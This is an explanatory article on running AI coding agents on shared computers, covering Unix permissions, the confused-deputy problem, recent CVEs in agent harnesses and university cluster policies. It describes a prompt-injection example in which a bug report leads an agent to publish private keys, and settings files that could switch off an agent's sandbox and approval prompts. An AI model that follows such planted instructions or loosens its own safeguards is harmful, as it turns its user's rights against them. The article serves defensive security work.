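# AI agents on shared computers and the single-user assumption

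## What a principal is and where the single-user assumption sits

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It can read and edit files, run commands, fetch web pages and send messages. Programmers and researchers now use agents routinely, often on machines they share with other people. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a guide from the University of Southern California's research computing centre, reports that thousands of people there work on the same file systems through a few entry machines, and that coding agents are available to all of them.

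Most agents are built on the single-user assumption, which is that one trusted person owns the machine, writes every instruction and may use every right the agent holds. This is close to true on a personal laptop. On a shared machine, however, people with different rights use the same files, credentials and message channels, and sometimes the same agent. Designers of multi-user operating systems have worked since the 1960s on how to enforce different users' rights on one machine.

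The running example throughout is a university lab that owns a server. Two researchers, Alice and Bob, have accounts on it and share some but not all of their data. Carol administers the server. The lab also keeps a public code repository, where anyone on the internet may report a bug or propose a change. Dave, a stranger, can post there but has no account on the server, and nobody in the lab has agreed to take instructions from him.

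### Accounts, processes and file permissions

A user account is the identity under which an operating system runs a program, and it determines what the program may access. On Linux, each account has a numeric user ID and belongs to one or more groups, each with a numeric group ID. A process is a running program. Every process has user and group IDs and passes copies of them to any process it starts, as the Linux manual page *credentials(7)* explains. When Alice logs in and opens a shell, the program that reads typed commands, the shell runs with her user ID. Almost every program she starts from the shell does too, though a few can switch to a different ID as they start.

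Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits: three for the owner, three for the group and three for everyone else. The bits in each set allow reading, writing and executing. The kernel, the core of the operating system, picks which set applies to a process by a fixed rule that the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes. If the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the owner's bits apply. If it doesn't, but one of the process's groups matches the file's group, the group's bits apply. Otherwise, the bits for everyone else apply.

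Suppose Alice gives a results file read and write permission for herself, read permission for the group "lab" and nothing for anyone else. Bob, a member of the group, can read the file but not change it. A visiting student outside the group gets an error when trying to open it. Carol can act as the superuser, the account with user ID 0, which on a traditional Unix system bypasses all these checks. The kernel decides using only the IDs and the permission bits, so it does not take into account who wrote the words that led to the command.

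### Machines that several people share

A shared host is a machine on which several people have accounts. The lab server is a small example. A login node is the machine where people log in to a computing cluster to edit files, compile programs and submit heavy work, which a scheduler then runs on other machines. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, the rules of another university computing centre, describes the centre's login nodes as shared by all users. A terminal server gives each of several people, often the staff of one organisation, their own desktop session on a single machine.

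A less obvious case is a continuous integration (CI) runner, a machine that automatically runs build and test jobs when something happens in a code repository. People seldom log in to it, but they share it through the material its jobs process. The lab's runner serves Alice and Bob whenever they change the code. If a job also reads bug reports or proposed changes from outside, the runner handles Dave's text as well.

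### Why time-sharing needed protection

Most large computers of the early 1960s ran jobs in batches. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) reported in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* that each programming error usually took several hours to remove this way, if not a whole day. Their alternative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was time-sharing, in which a supervisor program ran each user's program in turn for a short burst, often enough that everyone at a typewriter console seemed to have a responsive machine.

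The arrangement created a risk that different users' programs, when in memory together, could interfere with one another or with the supervisor, and that one user's input operation could overwrite another user's program. Corbató and colleagues therefore wanted hardware that protected memory and intercepted every attempt by a user's program to start input or output. Their first version avoided part of the problem by keeping only one user's program in memory at a time.

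Multics, a larger system that followed, had to do more than keep users apart, because its designers wanted people to build on each other's data and programs. *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System* (1965) ranks the protection of private files and the isolation of processes above even response time and convenience. The system also needed a way for users to share their work and a way to decide who could access it.

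### Principals and four design principles

The standard vocabulary for that decision comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Under this definition, the entity that may do something is also the one that answers for it afterwards, but agents tend to separate these roles.

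A principal in this sense need not correspond to one person. A researcher responsible for valuable data might use a second principal, with no access to that data, for unrelated work. A committee might form a principal that no member can use alone. For agents, the word has to cover instructions as well, so here a principal is a person or organisation whose instructions count, and to whom a system grants rights and attributes actions. Alice, Bob and Carol are principals on the lab server, with different rights, but Dave is not. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the intruder on a shared system may be an otherwise legitimate user, so Bob's account on this server does not entitle him to Alice's files.

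Their paper lists eight design principles, four of which are most relevant to agents. Least privilege means every program and user should operate with the fewest rights the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage. An agent that Alice asks to repair some tests needs access to her project directory but not her email password.

Complete mediation means the system must check every access to every object for authority. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" notes that this requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. That requirement is hard to meet once a language model stands between the request and the action.

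Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If programs had access unless a rule forbade it, a faulty rule would tend to let in someone who should be kept out, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Least common mechanism means minimizing the machinery that several users share and all depend on, because each shared piece could carry information from one user to another. An agent that serves both Alice and Bob is a large shared piece. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one should be reviewed carefully but may still be acceptable.

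### From Alice's request to a running process

A language model by itself only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. On the lab server, one turn of this loop might go as follows.

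1. Alice logs in and starts the agent in her project directory. The harness is now a process with her user ID.
2. She types a request to fix the failing tests. The harness combines it with standing instructions from files in the project and with the earlier conversation, and sends the whole to the model, which usually runs on the provider's computers.
3. The model returns a request to run the test suite.
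4. The harness compares this request with its permission rules, and then runs the command, refuses it or asks Alice.
5. If the command may run, the harness starts a new process for it, which inherits Alice's user and group IDs.
6. The tests open files, and the kernel checks each access against Alice's permissions.
7. The harness adds the output to the model's input, and the loop starts again.

From the fifth step on, the kernel cannot distinguish this command from one Alice typed herself. So, as Anthropic says, the agent can do whatever the user can do from the command line.

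At the last step, other people's words can also reach the agent, because command output, files in shared directories and bug reports all enter the same input as Alice's request. Prompt injection is text in this material that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, Dave might post a bug report asking readers to run a "diagnostic" command that actually publishes the private keys in the user's home directory. If Alice's agent runs the command and no rule in the harness stops it, the kernel allows access to the keys because the process has Alice's user ID. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy because it uses one party's rights to benefit another who lacks them.

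An agent can receive a bad instruction without any injection. If Bob is allowed to message an agent that runs under Alice's account and asks it for her unpublished results, his message is an instruction, so the model has not mistaken data for a command. The fault is that the agent carries out his request with Alice's rights rather than Bob's.

### Where the assumption enters the design

The single-user assumption appears in the model's input format, the harness and the product makers' stated trust model. The usual chat format has a single "user" role, however many people are typing.

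In the harness, the single-user assumption means that an agent inherits the rights of the person who starts it. HelixML's *Your agent shouldn't be you* (2026), a post by a company that sells software for running coding agents, explains that an agent on a laptop picks up its owner's code-hosting credentials, login keys and cloud sessions because the owner started it. HelixML considers this fine for one agent doing one thing on one machine while somebody watches. The company has a commercial interest in that distinction because it sells a separate product for every other case, but its description of the default agrees with Anthropic's. Separate accounts could narrow the agent's rights, since accounts do act as a security boundary, but *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* (Alpert, 2025) observes that in practice everyone does all their work under one.

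On a shared host, the rights an agent inherits cause trouble even when nobody is hostile. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, guidance from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), warns that agents often search the file tree to orient themselves. A search that starts from a high-level directory may be trivial on a laptop but can slow the centre's file system for everyone. NCAR holds the account holder fully responsible for what the agent does, as does Purdue. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits unattended agents from controlling commands, files or jobs on its clusters.

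USC CARC changed the harness instead. In the supported software, its administrators installed rules that users cannot loosen and a check that runs before the agent's shell and file actions. The check blocks a destructive command aimed at another group's directory even where Unix permissions would allow it. Those permissions were more or less adequate when people typed each command themselves and knew whose directory it would affect. USC CARC reports no count of accidents, so its rules are evidence of what inherited rights permit but not of how often agents do damage. It also concedes that users can avoid the rules by installing their own copy of one of the tools.

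### OpenClaw's statement of scope

The clearest statement of the assumption comes from OpenClaw, an assistant that people reach through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack and that can run commands, read files and send messages. Its central component, the gateway, authenticates callers, routes messages and applies policy on tools. According to its *Security trust model*, OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single "operator" or a team whose members trust each other. (OpenClaw calls the trusted user the "operator"; here, as in other discussions of agents, the word means whoever configures an agent for others to use.) Users who do not trust one another need separate gateways and agents, ideally under separate accounts or on separate machines.

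OpenClaw's maintainers spell out the consequences. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. A conversation's identifier is used to route messages, not to authorize the sender. By default, an agent can read other users' conversations on the same gateway. Commands on the host also run without approval prompts by default, which the maintainers say is intentional.

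The maintainers apply the same boundary to security reports, closing as "no-action" any that assume hostile users on one shared gateway. They also close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). Under these rules, a report that Bob could use a shared agent to fetch Alice's files would describe expected behaviour.

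This choice makes sense for the many people who run a personal assistant on a machine that only they use. For them, roles and per-person rights would add code, and therefore errors, for no benefit. The statement also avoids promising protection that the software cannot provide. OpenClaw's approval prompts do not track everything that an interpreter might load and run, so they cannot keep hostile users apart. The maintainers tell people to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what a manipulated model could reach. Users who read this know what protection to arrange elsewhere.

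Groups like the lab lose out. Alice and Bob can each run a gateway under their own account, and the kernel will still share files between them through group permissions, but they give up a common agent that knows both people's work and treats each according to that person's rights. An earlier version of OpenClaw's guidance described a "single-user, personal-assistant model", though it already accepted an agent shared by one company team for business use only. The current version includes the mutually trusting team in its basic definition. That is a realistic concession, but trust within a team is seldom uniform: Alice may be happy for Bob to see her code but not her referee reports. If an agent answers everyone in a Slack workspace, each new member also gains the agent's authority without anyone deciding to grant it.

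Separate gateways help even less with Dave, because he doesn't need to be a user of Alice's gateway to reach her agent. The agent may read his bug report during its ordinary work for her.

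## Files, settings and local ports that users of one machine share

Even when the model makes no mistake, a harness can expose one user to another by keeping a file, its settings or a network service where other accounts can reach them. Programs had such faults long before agents existed. A well-known early case comes from the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), the MIT system that Corbató and colleagues described in 1962.

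*On Building Systems That Will Fail*, Corbató's 1991 Turing Award lecture, describes an afternoon when everyone who logged in to CTSS received the entire password file in place of the usual message of the day. This went on for 15 or 20 minutes, until a user called the system administrator. The staff shut the system down and spent the next twelve hours changing everyone's password.

CTSS gave each user a directory of files. It treated the system itself as a kind of user, whose directory held the password file and the message of the day. Originally, only one person at a time could log in to that directory. When there were about a dozen system programmers, they found this rule a bottleneck and persuaded Corbató to let more than one of them log in at once. But the standard text editor gave its temporary file the same name every time it ran, because its designers had assumed that only one person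 would edit in a directory at a time. When two programmers edited system files at once, their temporary files were swapped, and the contents of the password file were used as the message of the day.

Corbató concluded that design errors often develop as people add new uses to a system and forget its early assumptions. The editor had worked correctly under the old rule. People make a similar change when they take agents written for personal laptops and install them on shared hosts.

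### Replies and extensions in a shared temporary directory

On Linux, programs conventionally keep short-lived files in a directory called /tmp, where every account can create files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command named /copy that saved the agent's reply there. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), the command always used the path /tmp/claude/response.md, whoever ran it. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded security flaw.)

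Claude Code set the directory's mode to 0755 and the file's to 0644. A mode represents the nine permission bits as three digits after a leading zero, one each for the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit adds up the permissions granted, with reading counted as 4, writing as 2 and executing as 1. On a directory, reading means listing the names in it, writing means adding or removing entries, and executing means passing through it to reach a file.

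| | Mode | Alice, the owner | Bob, in the group or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory /tmp/claude | 0755 | 7: list, add, remove and pass through | 5: list and pass through |
| File response.md | 0644 | 6: read and write | 4: read |

After Alice used /copy, Bob could read the reply but not change or replace it. The modes did not let him read the rest of her session, such as her requests or the files the agent had read, except where the reply repeated them.

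However, an agent explaining why a database connection fails may quote the password in its reply. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* rates the potential confidentiality loss as high because replies may contain secrets, credentials and code, whereas the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates it as low. Partly for this reason, Red Hat rates the overall severity at 6.8 out of 10, compared with the NVD's 6.1.

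The fixed path also let another user create the directory first. If Bob had done so before Alice used the command, he could have placed a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, where the reply would go. Alice's process would then have overwritten a file that Bob had no permission to change. Both problems came from the location and permissions that the harness chose, since the kernel applied its rules correctly.

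The Pi coding agent had a related fault, CVE-2026-54328, that could make Alice's agent run Bob's code. Pi can load extensions, or add-on packages of code, for a single session. According to the advisory in Corgea's *Pi Agent*, Pi put these packages under the shared temporary directory, at a path anyone could work out from public information about the package. If something already existed at that path, Pi loaded it as the package. Extensions run with the rights of whoever started Pi, so code Bob had left there would run as Alice.

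Bob had to wait for Alice to load the matching extension, but he did not have to win a race against her process. The advisory lists shared development machines, CI runners and cluster login nodes as at risk. Windows and macOS normally give each user a separate temporary directory, so the same code was usually harmless there. A developer who tested Pi only on a Mac would probably not have noticed the problem.

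OSV's *CVE-2026-54328* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the fault a severity of 7.3. Two researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported it on 29 May 2026, and Pi's maintainers released a fix on 4 June. Pi now keeps these packages in a folder in each user's home directory, with mode 0700 so that other ordinary accounts cannot enter it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54328* (2026) lists no patched version for the package under Pi's former name, so its users have to move to the new package.

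Established remedies include private directories and exclusive creation, in which a program asks the kernel to create a file only if nothing, not even a symbolic link, already has that name. The kernel checks the name and creates the file in one step, so another process cannot intervene. A file or link that Bob had planted would cause an error instead of redirecting Alice's data. Keeping the reply secret also requires a file mode that gives other users no access.

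Administrators can also solve the problem for all programs at once. The Littlest JupyterHub is software that lets many people run computational notebooks on one server. Its *Security Considerations* describes the shared /tmp as "a consistent source of security issues". The developers use a Linux feature to give each user a private /tmp, and they close home directories to users outside the owner's group.

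Separation by user would not have prevented the CTSS incident, because both programmers were working in one directory as the same system user. It also would not help Alice if she ran two agent sessions at once and both saved replies under the same file name. Each session therefore needs its own folder or file name. Claude Code's fix in version 2.1.128 handles both cases. According to Red Hat, the new paths are separate for each user and contain a random part, and the command guards against symbolic links.

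### One settings file for everyone

Many harnesses read a machine-wide settings file as well as each user's own, so an administrator like Carol can set rules for every agent on the machine. USC CARC uses this feature to apply rules and checks to the agents on its clusters. The files are under /etc, the Linux directory for system settings, and belong to the superuser, so ordinary users can't edit them. Before relying on the live check, the centre's staff ran hundreds of made-up tool calls through it without executing them, then tested the agents in more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster.

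Machine-wide settings are safe only if ordinary users cannot create or change the folder that holds them. *CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), a study by the security company Cymulate, examined four tools on Windows: Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each read machine-wide settings from its own subfolder of C:\ProgramData, which Windows provides for data that applies to all users. Ordinary users can create subfolders there by default. The tools' installers had not created the subfolders, and the tools did not check who owned the settings before loading them, so the first user to create a tool's subfolder could write its settings for everyone.

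In each tool, those settings could include a command that runs automatically at a certain event, such as the start of a session. The command runs with the rights of the person using the tool, outside any sandbox. If the lab also had a Windows terminal server and Bob created the folder, his command would run as Alice when she used her agent. It would run with administrator rights if Carol used hers from an administrator account. Neither would see a warning. In Codex, the same settings file could also turn off the sandbox and all approval prompts.

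Machine-wide settings do not always take precedence over each user's own, although Kalendarov and colleagues describe them that way. OpenAI's *Config basics* ranks Codex's system settings below the user's. If Alice had chosen her own approval policy, it would have overridden Bob's, which would still have applied to anyone who had not set one.

The vendors responded very differently:

| Tool | Settings file under C:\ProgramData | Vendor's response by 17 June 2026 |
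|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ClaudeCode\managed-settings.json | After a report on 5 January, moved the settings to the write-protected Program Files folder and emailed affected customers beforehand |
| Cursor | Cursor\hooks.json | Gave no formal verdict on a report of 12 January |
| Codex CLI | openai\codex\config.toml | Reproduced the fault after a report on 16 February, then marked it unresolved and committed to no fix |
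| Gemini CLI | gemini-cli\system-defaults.json | Replied that it would update the documentation |

Other evidence supports most of what Cymulate's study found, although Cymulate sells security testing and the study advertises its product. NVD's *CVE-2026-35603 Detail* confirms the fault in Claude Code and gives 2.1.75 as the first fixed version. According to the study, OpenAI's bug-reporting programme reproduced the fault in Codex, and Google replied without disputing the one in Gemini CLI. Only Cymulate's tests support the finding on Cursor, which is nearly six months old, so Cursor may have changed since.

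According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, Gemini CLI still reads the defaults file that Cymulate tested, along with a system settings file that overrides all others. *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* places the system settings file in the same folder and says administrators should protect it with file permissions. For companies, Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* recommends central controls that nobody can change on the machine itself.

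This leaves a gap when nobody administers the tool. If Alice installs Gemini CLI on a shared Windows machine for her own use, Carol may not know there is a folder to protect. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the software would ignore machine-wide settings until an administrator had secured their location.

OpenAI's position is less clear. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* now lists Codex's starting defaults for Windows in the user's home directory, where other ordinary users normally can't write. But Codex still reads a second file, requirements.toml, from the ProgramData subfolder that Cymulate examined. This file can define commands that run automatically, and the documentation describes no check on who owns the folder. Without such a check, a requirements file planted by another user would pose a greater risk than the defaults file in Cymulate's test, because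 Alice's own settings could not override it.

The usual remedy has two parts. The installer creates the folder and allows only administrators to write to it, or uses a location that Windows already protects. Before loading the file, the harness checks that an administrator owns both the file and the folder and that ordinary users can't change either. This check still matters if the folder wasn't set up correctly, for instance because someone created it before the installer ran.

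### Services on the local network address

Programs on one machine often communicate through ports, which are numbered endpoints for network connections. A service that listens on the loopback address (127.0.0.1, or "localhost") accepts connections only from the same machine. On a shared host, programs from every account can connect to it, because the loopback address belongs to the machine rather than to a user. A port has no owner or permission bits for the kernel to check, and an ordinary network connection does not identify the account that opened it. Developers who work on a laptop can easily come to think of such a service as private.

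According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail*, versions of the coding agent OpenCode before 1.0.216 automatically started a web server that required no authentication and let any local process run shell commands with the user's permissions. If Alice had used OpenCode on the lab server, any of Bob's programs there could have run commands as Alice.

Some websites could also reach the server, because it accepted requests from pages open in the user's browser. *CVE-2026-46409* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the same weakness in another agent, OpenYak. So it can be wrong to assume that every local connection comes from the owner, even on a machine with one user.

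Collisions can also happen by accident. *Remote Servers*, a guide from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes two people who each run RStudio, a program for statistical work, on separate compute nodes. Both connect through the same login node on the default port. The second person can end up in the first person's session, with access to that person's data. Choosing another port makes this less likely, but someone else may pick the same one. Not every centre has a firewall to prevent this. Clemson University warns that nothing on its cluster stops other users from connecting to a port, and tells people not to open one without authentication.

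Programs on the same machine can communicate through a Unix socket, which appears in the file system like a file. To connect, a program needs permission to reach and use that file. If Alice's agent puts its socket in a directory with mode 0700, Bob's programs can't connect to it. The service listening on the socket can also get the connecting account's ID from the kernel. BSC recommends such a socket for the connection through the login node. On the compute node, it accepts an ordinary localhost port only if the user has exclusive use of the node.

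Administrators can apply a similar rule to ordinary ports. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) describes a system at MIT that allows a connection when the same user owns the programs at both ends. It also allows connections to port numbers below 1024, which Linux normally reserves for system services, and to or from accounts that administrators have exempted. Users who want to share a service can switch their session to a project group. The system would have protected Alice from Bob without any change to OpenCode, but it would not separate her agent from her other programs, because they all run under her account.

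### What computing centres tell their users

Research computing centres disagree about whether agents should be allowed on login nodes. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* forbids them there and requires users to start agents on a compute node assigned by the scheduler. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, gives the same instruction because agents can start long-running processes and use memory and processor time that everyone shares. Purdue RCAC allows light use. NERSC, a US national computing centre, usually lets people launch an agent from a login node and run small programs, but not long or demanding jobs.

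Other centres adapt their computing environments for coding agents. Aalto University in Finland has set up a separate login server for coding tools, and Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* warns that administrators will stop agents that make the system unstable. The University of Utah CHPC supplies three coding agents that come with instructions about its clusters.

Centres also differ on how closely a person must supervise an agent. NCAR tells users not to turn on modes that run commands without asking. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* goes further. It bans unattended agents, including any workflow in which an agent repeatedly acts without approval for each action, and it does not count safeguards that exist only in the agent's instructions as oversight.

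Most of these rules aim to prevent overload and accidental damage, and their effect on the faults described above is mixed. A compute node that Alice has to herself keeps Bob away from her local ports and from any temporary directory on that node. A node that runs several users' jobs at once gives her neither protection. Aalto's separate server protects other researchers from the agents' load, but its users still share a machine.

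Because users share files, NERSC recommends a mode in which the agent can write only inside its working directory, though it can still read whatever its user can read. Aalto Scientific Computing warns that selecting a project directory does not necessarily keep an agent out of the user's home directory, which may hold login keys. It therefore suggests a container, an isolated environment that exposes only the files a project needs.

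The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer, notes that agents often run a short program by putting its whole text on the command line, where other users may be able to see it. By default, Linux lets every account list running processes along with their command lines. If Alice's agent includes a password in such a command, Bob could read it while the command runs.

Administrators can hide each user's processes from other users, but this protects only one part of a shared system. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) lists seven areas of a cluster where users may observe or affect one another: processes, the job scheduler, file systems, networks, web applications, accelerators such as graphics processors, and containers. It applies separate protections to each.

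Several other centres share NCAR's and Purdue's rule that users are responsible for what their agents do. The rule gives Alice a reason to supervise her agent, but it works badly when another user has tampered with the agent's files. If Bob planted a command in a machine-wide settings file, it would run under Alice's account, and the centre would initially hold her responsible.

### Old faults in new software

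These are arguably ordinary bugs with little connection to AI. Kalendarov and colleagues call the Windows fault old-fashioned and note that it involves no decision by the model. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses already has categories for unsafe temporary files and for loading files from untrusted locations. The RStudio collision doesn't involve an agent either. Slides in MIT LLSC's *Enhanced User Separation* (2024) make the broader point that people on research clusters often have to run software that nobody designed for such machines and that is difficult or impossible to adapt.

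The objection is right about what caused these faults and how to fix them. All of them would exist even if the model resisted every prompt injection, and the repairs use techniques that programmers have known for decades.

Agents make such leaks more serious, though. An editor's temporary file contains what someone was editing, but an agent's reply can combine parts of any file its user can read, including credentials the user did not know the agent had opened. Agents also store valuable credentials of their own. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Earendil-Works/Pi-Coding-Agent package* (2026) lists another fault in Pi, which could expose stored keys for model providers to other local users while Pi was saving them.

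People also have less chance to notice the exposure when an agent causes it. OpenCode started its server automatically, whereas the RStudio users in Barcelona open their ports themselves and can follow advice about them. Someone who types a password into a command may know that others can see it, but an agent may write many commands that its user never reads closely.

Machine-wide settings also matter more for agents. Editor and shell settings can name commands to run too, so this route into another user's account existed before agents. But an agent's settings may also contain its approval rules and sandbox configuration, which limit a program that otherwise has all its user's rights. In the Codex case, one file could both run a command and remove those limits.

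No one knows how often such faults harm anyone. The Cymulate study and the advisories for Pi and Claude Code describe what one user could do to another, but report no victims. Severity scores are a poor guide to risk on shared hosts. NVD lists a medium score of 5.4 for the Claude Code settings fault. Exploiting it requires a Windows machine with several users and a victim who starts the tool. Both conditions are routine on a terminal server where staff use Claude Code every day.

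## Whose rights the agent uses when it acts

Even if Carol fixed every fault of this kind on the lab server, so that Bob could no longer reach Alice's data through a misplaced file or an open port, he might still get it by asking the agent. An agent that serves the whole lab must be able to open Alice's files to help her, and the kernel checks only whether the agent may open them, not who asked it to. Designers of time-sharing systems met this problem in ordinary programs in the 1970s and disagreed about the remedy.

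### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave designers a common way to describe who may do what. Each row of his access matrix stands for a domain, which is a context with certain rights in which a program can run. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the domain's rights over the object. Part of the lab server's matrix might look like this:

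| | Alice's referee reports | Shared code | Usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | owner, read, write | read, write | none |
| Bob | none | read, write | none |
| Carol | none | read | owner, read, write |

The referee reports are confidential, so only Alice has access. Carol maintains the usage log, which records how much each person uses the server. Her row shows the rights of her ordinary account, since the superuser has every right to every file.

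Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add rights over it to any row, so Alice can let Bob read the reports. A domain that isn't the owner can pass on a right only if the right carries a marker called the copy flag. Lampson argued that without this flag, nobody could stop a subordinate program that still had bugs from giving access away. An agent running under Alice's account poses a similar risk because it has her rights as owner and could open the reports to the whole lab with one command.

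Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems store it as separate columns or rows. An access control list is one object's column, stored with that object. The nine Unix permission bits are a compressed version of such a list. A system can instead store each row with its domain, as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it.

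Lampson observed that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply just as strongly to programs, so a program can have its own domain, with its own row in the access matrix. Difficulties start when the program also works for people who have their own rows.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time-sharing services. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" because he changed inessential details. The story is about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

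1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
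4. The same directory held BILL, the company's billing records.
5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user supplied the name of the file but had no right to write to it. The staff had given the compiler that right so that it could write to STAT. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to BILL, not whether the user could.

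Hardy considered making the compiler inspect file names but found no rule that worked. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to a file in SYSX. Rejecting the file name BILL would not have been enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and the staff might add more.

In his view, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the license. In lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the changes come in a different order. The compiler already updates the billing file, and the problem starts when its programmers let users choose where the debugging output goes. Either change is harmless without the other, so a reviewer who looks only at the latest one may find nothing wrong.

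Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and could not specify to the operating system which one to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) connects this confusion with ambient authority, defined as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter. Unix file permissions work this way, because a program that opens a file gives the kernel the file's name but no credentials.

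### One service account for Alice and Bob

Suppose Carol sets up an agent that Alice and Bob can both message. It runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own row in the matrix:

| | Alice's referee reports | Shared code | Usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's service account | read | read, write | write |

Alice has let the agent read the reports because she wants help summarizing them. The agent writes to the log to record how much each person uses it.

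Bob now asks the agent for a summary of Alice's reports. The model requests the file, the harness tries to open it, and the kernel allows this because the service account may read it. Bob gets his summary even though his cell in that column is empty. As at Tymshare, one person chose the object and another had supplied the right for a different purpose. Alice meant the agent to use this right only for her, but file permissions cannot record that limit.

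The problem is harder with agents than it was with the compiler. The compiler wrote files for a few known purposes, so its programmers could at least work out whose authority each purpose needed. An agent writes its commands as it works, so nobody has decided in advance whose authority each part of a command should use. A single shell command could read the reports, change the code and write to the log.

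The model might refuse Bob's request if the harness specifies who is asking and what Alice wants to keep private. But that depends on the model's judgement each time, which Bob might sway with a persuasive message. Changing which rights the kernel checks is better, because Bob's wording can't affect the kernel's check.

### Running with the requester's rights

The most direct remedy is to run each command with the rights of the person who asked for it. Unix has long supported this, because each process has more than one user ID. The real user ID normally shows who started the process, and the effective user ID determines what it may do. The two are usually the same.

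A process's real and effective user IDs differ when someone runs a set-user-ID program. The program's file carries a special permission bit, which makes the kernel use the file owner's ID as the effective ID. The real ID remains that of the person who ran the program. The Unix command for changing a password traditionally works this way. Alice can run it, but it needs the superuser's rights to edit the file that holds everyone's password data. The command is designed to be a deputy, acting for Alice with the superuser's rights, and it uses the real ID to determine whose password she may change.

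A process with the superuser's rights can also switch to an ordinary user's ID. A launcher for the lab's agent could do this for each request. For Bob's request, it would start a new process, switch it to Bob's user and group IDs, and then run the agent's tools in it. The kernel would apply Bob's row, so the agent could change the shared code for him but not read the reports.

One trap in these mechanisms is a delay between checking and acting. A program with extra rights might check whether the real user may open a file and then open it with its own rights. Between those steps, the user could replace the file with a symbolic link to another one. Switching to the user's ID first is safer, because the kernel then checks permission as it opens the file.

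Another mistake is to give up only some of the extra rights. Unix also keeps a saved user ID, so that a program can put aside its extra rights and take them back later. If the launcher changed only the effective ID, code running in Bob's process might be able to regain the superuser's rights. The launcher must also change the process's groups before it changes the user ID, because afterwards it no longer has permission to change them. It must also check that each change succeeded.

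A set-user-ID program also inherits things that its caller controls, such as environment variables, the current directory and open files. These can affect which code the program loads or where it writes. Linux ignores some of the most dangerous variables when it starts such a program, but the programmer has to deal with the rest.

The launcher has to be able to act as any user, so an error in it could expose everyone. It should therefore be small, and it should identify the requester and switch to that user's account before anything the model has written runs.

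Even with a perfect switch, if Alice's reports are already in a conversation that the agent shares with Bob, he can ask about them without opening a file. The switch also doesn't prevent prompt injection, because Alice's agent still has her rights when it reads Dave's bug report.

### Allowing only what both may do

A stricter rule allows an action only if the agent's account and the requester both have the right to it. In the matrix, only the entries that appear in both rows count. When Alice asks, the agent can read the reports but can't change them or share them as their owner could, because its own row contains only "read". When Bob asks, it can't read them.

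This rule protects Alice from the agent's mistakes as well as from Bob, as long as the agent's row stays narrow. Keeping it narrow is difficult when the agent serves a whole lab, because each new kind of task adds rights to the row. The row may eventually include nearly everything that any user needs, and the rule then offers little more protection than running with the requester's rights.

Both arrangements also break the usage log. The agent has to record what Bob uses, but Bob has no right to write to the log. If Carol gave him that right, he could alter his own record.

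### Tasks that need rights from two sources

Tymshare had the same difficulty. If the compiler had run only with the user's rights, BILL would have been safe, but the compiler could not have written its statistics. The staff therefore added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by explicitly choosing either the license or the user's authority. If it chose the user's authority for debugging output, an attempt to open BILL would fail, as it should.

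Hardy thought this remedy inadequate. Some of the company's programs needed more than two authorities, some kinds of authority did not concern files, and there was no obvious way to generalize the mechanism. The changes also spread through the system. Its rules for opening files were already so complicated that the last time he wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission made some previously secure programs insecure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs.

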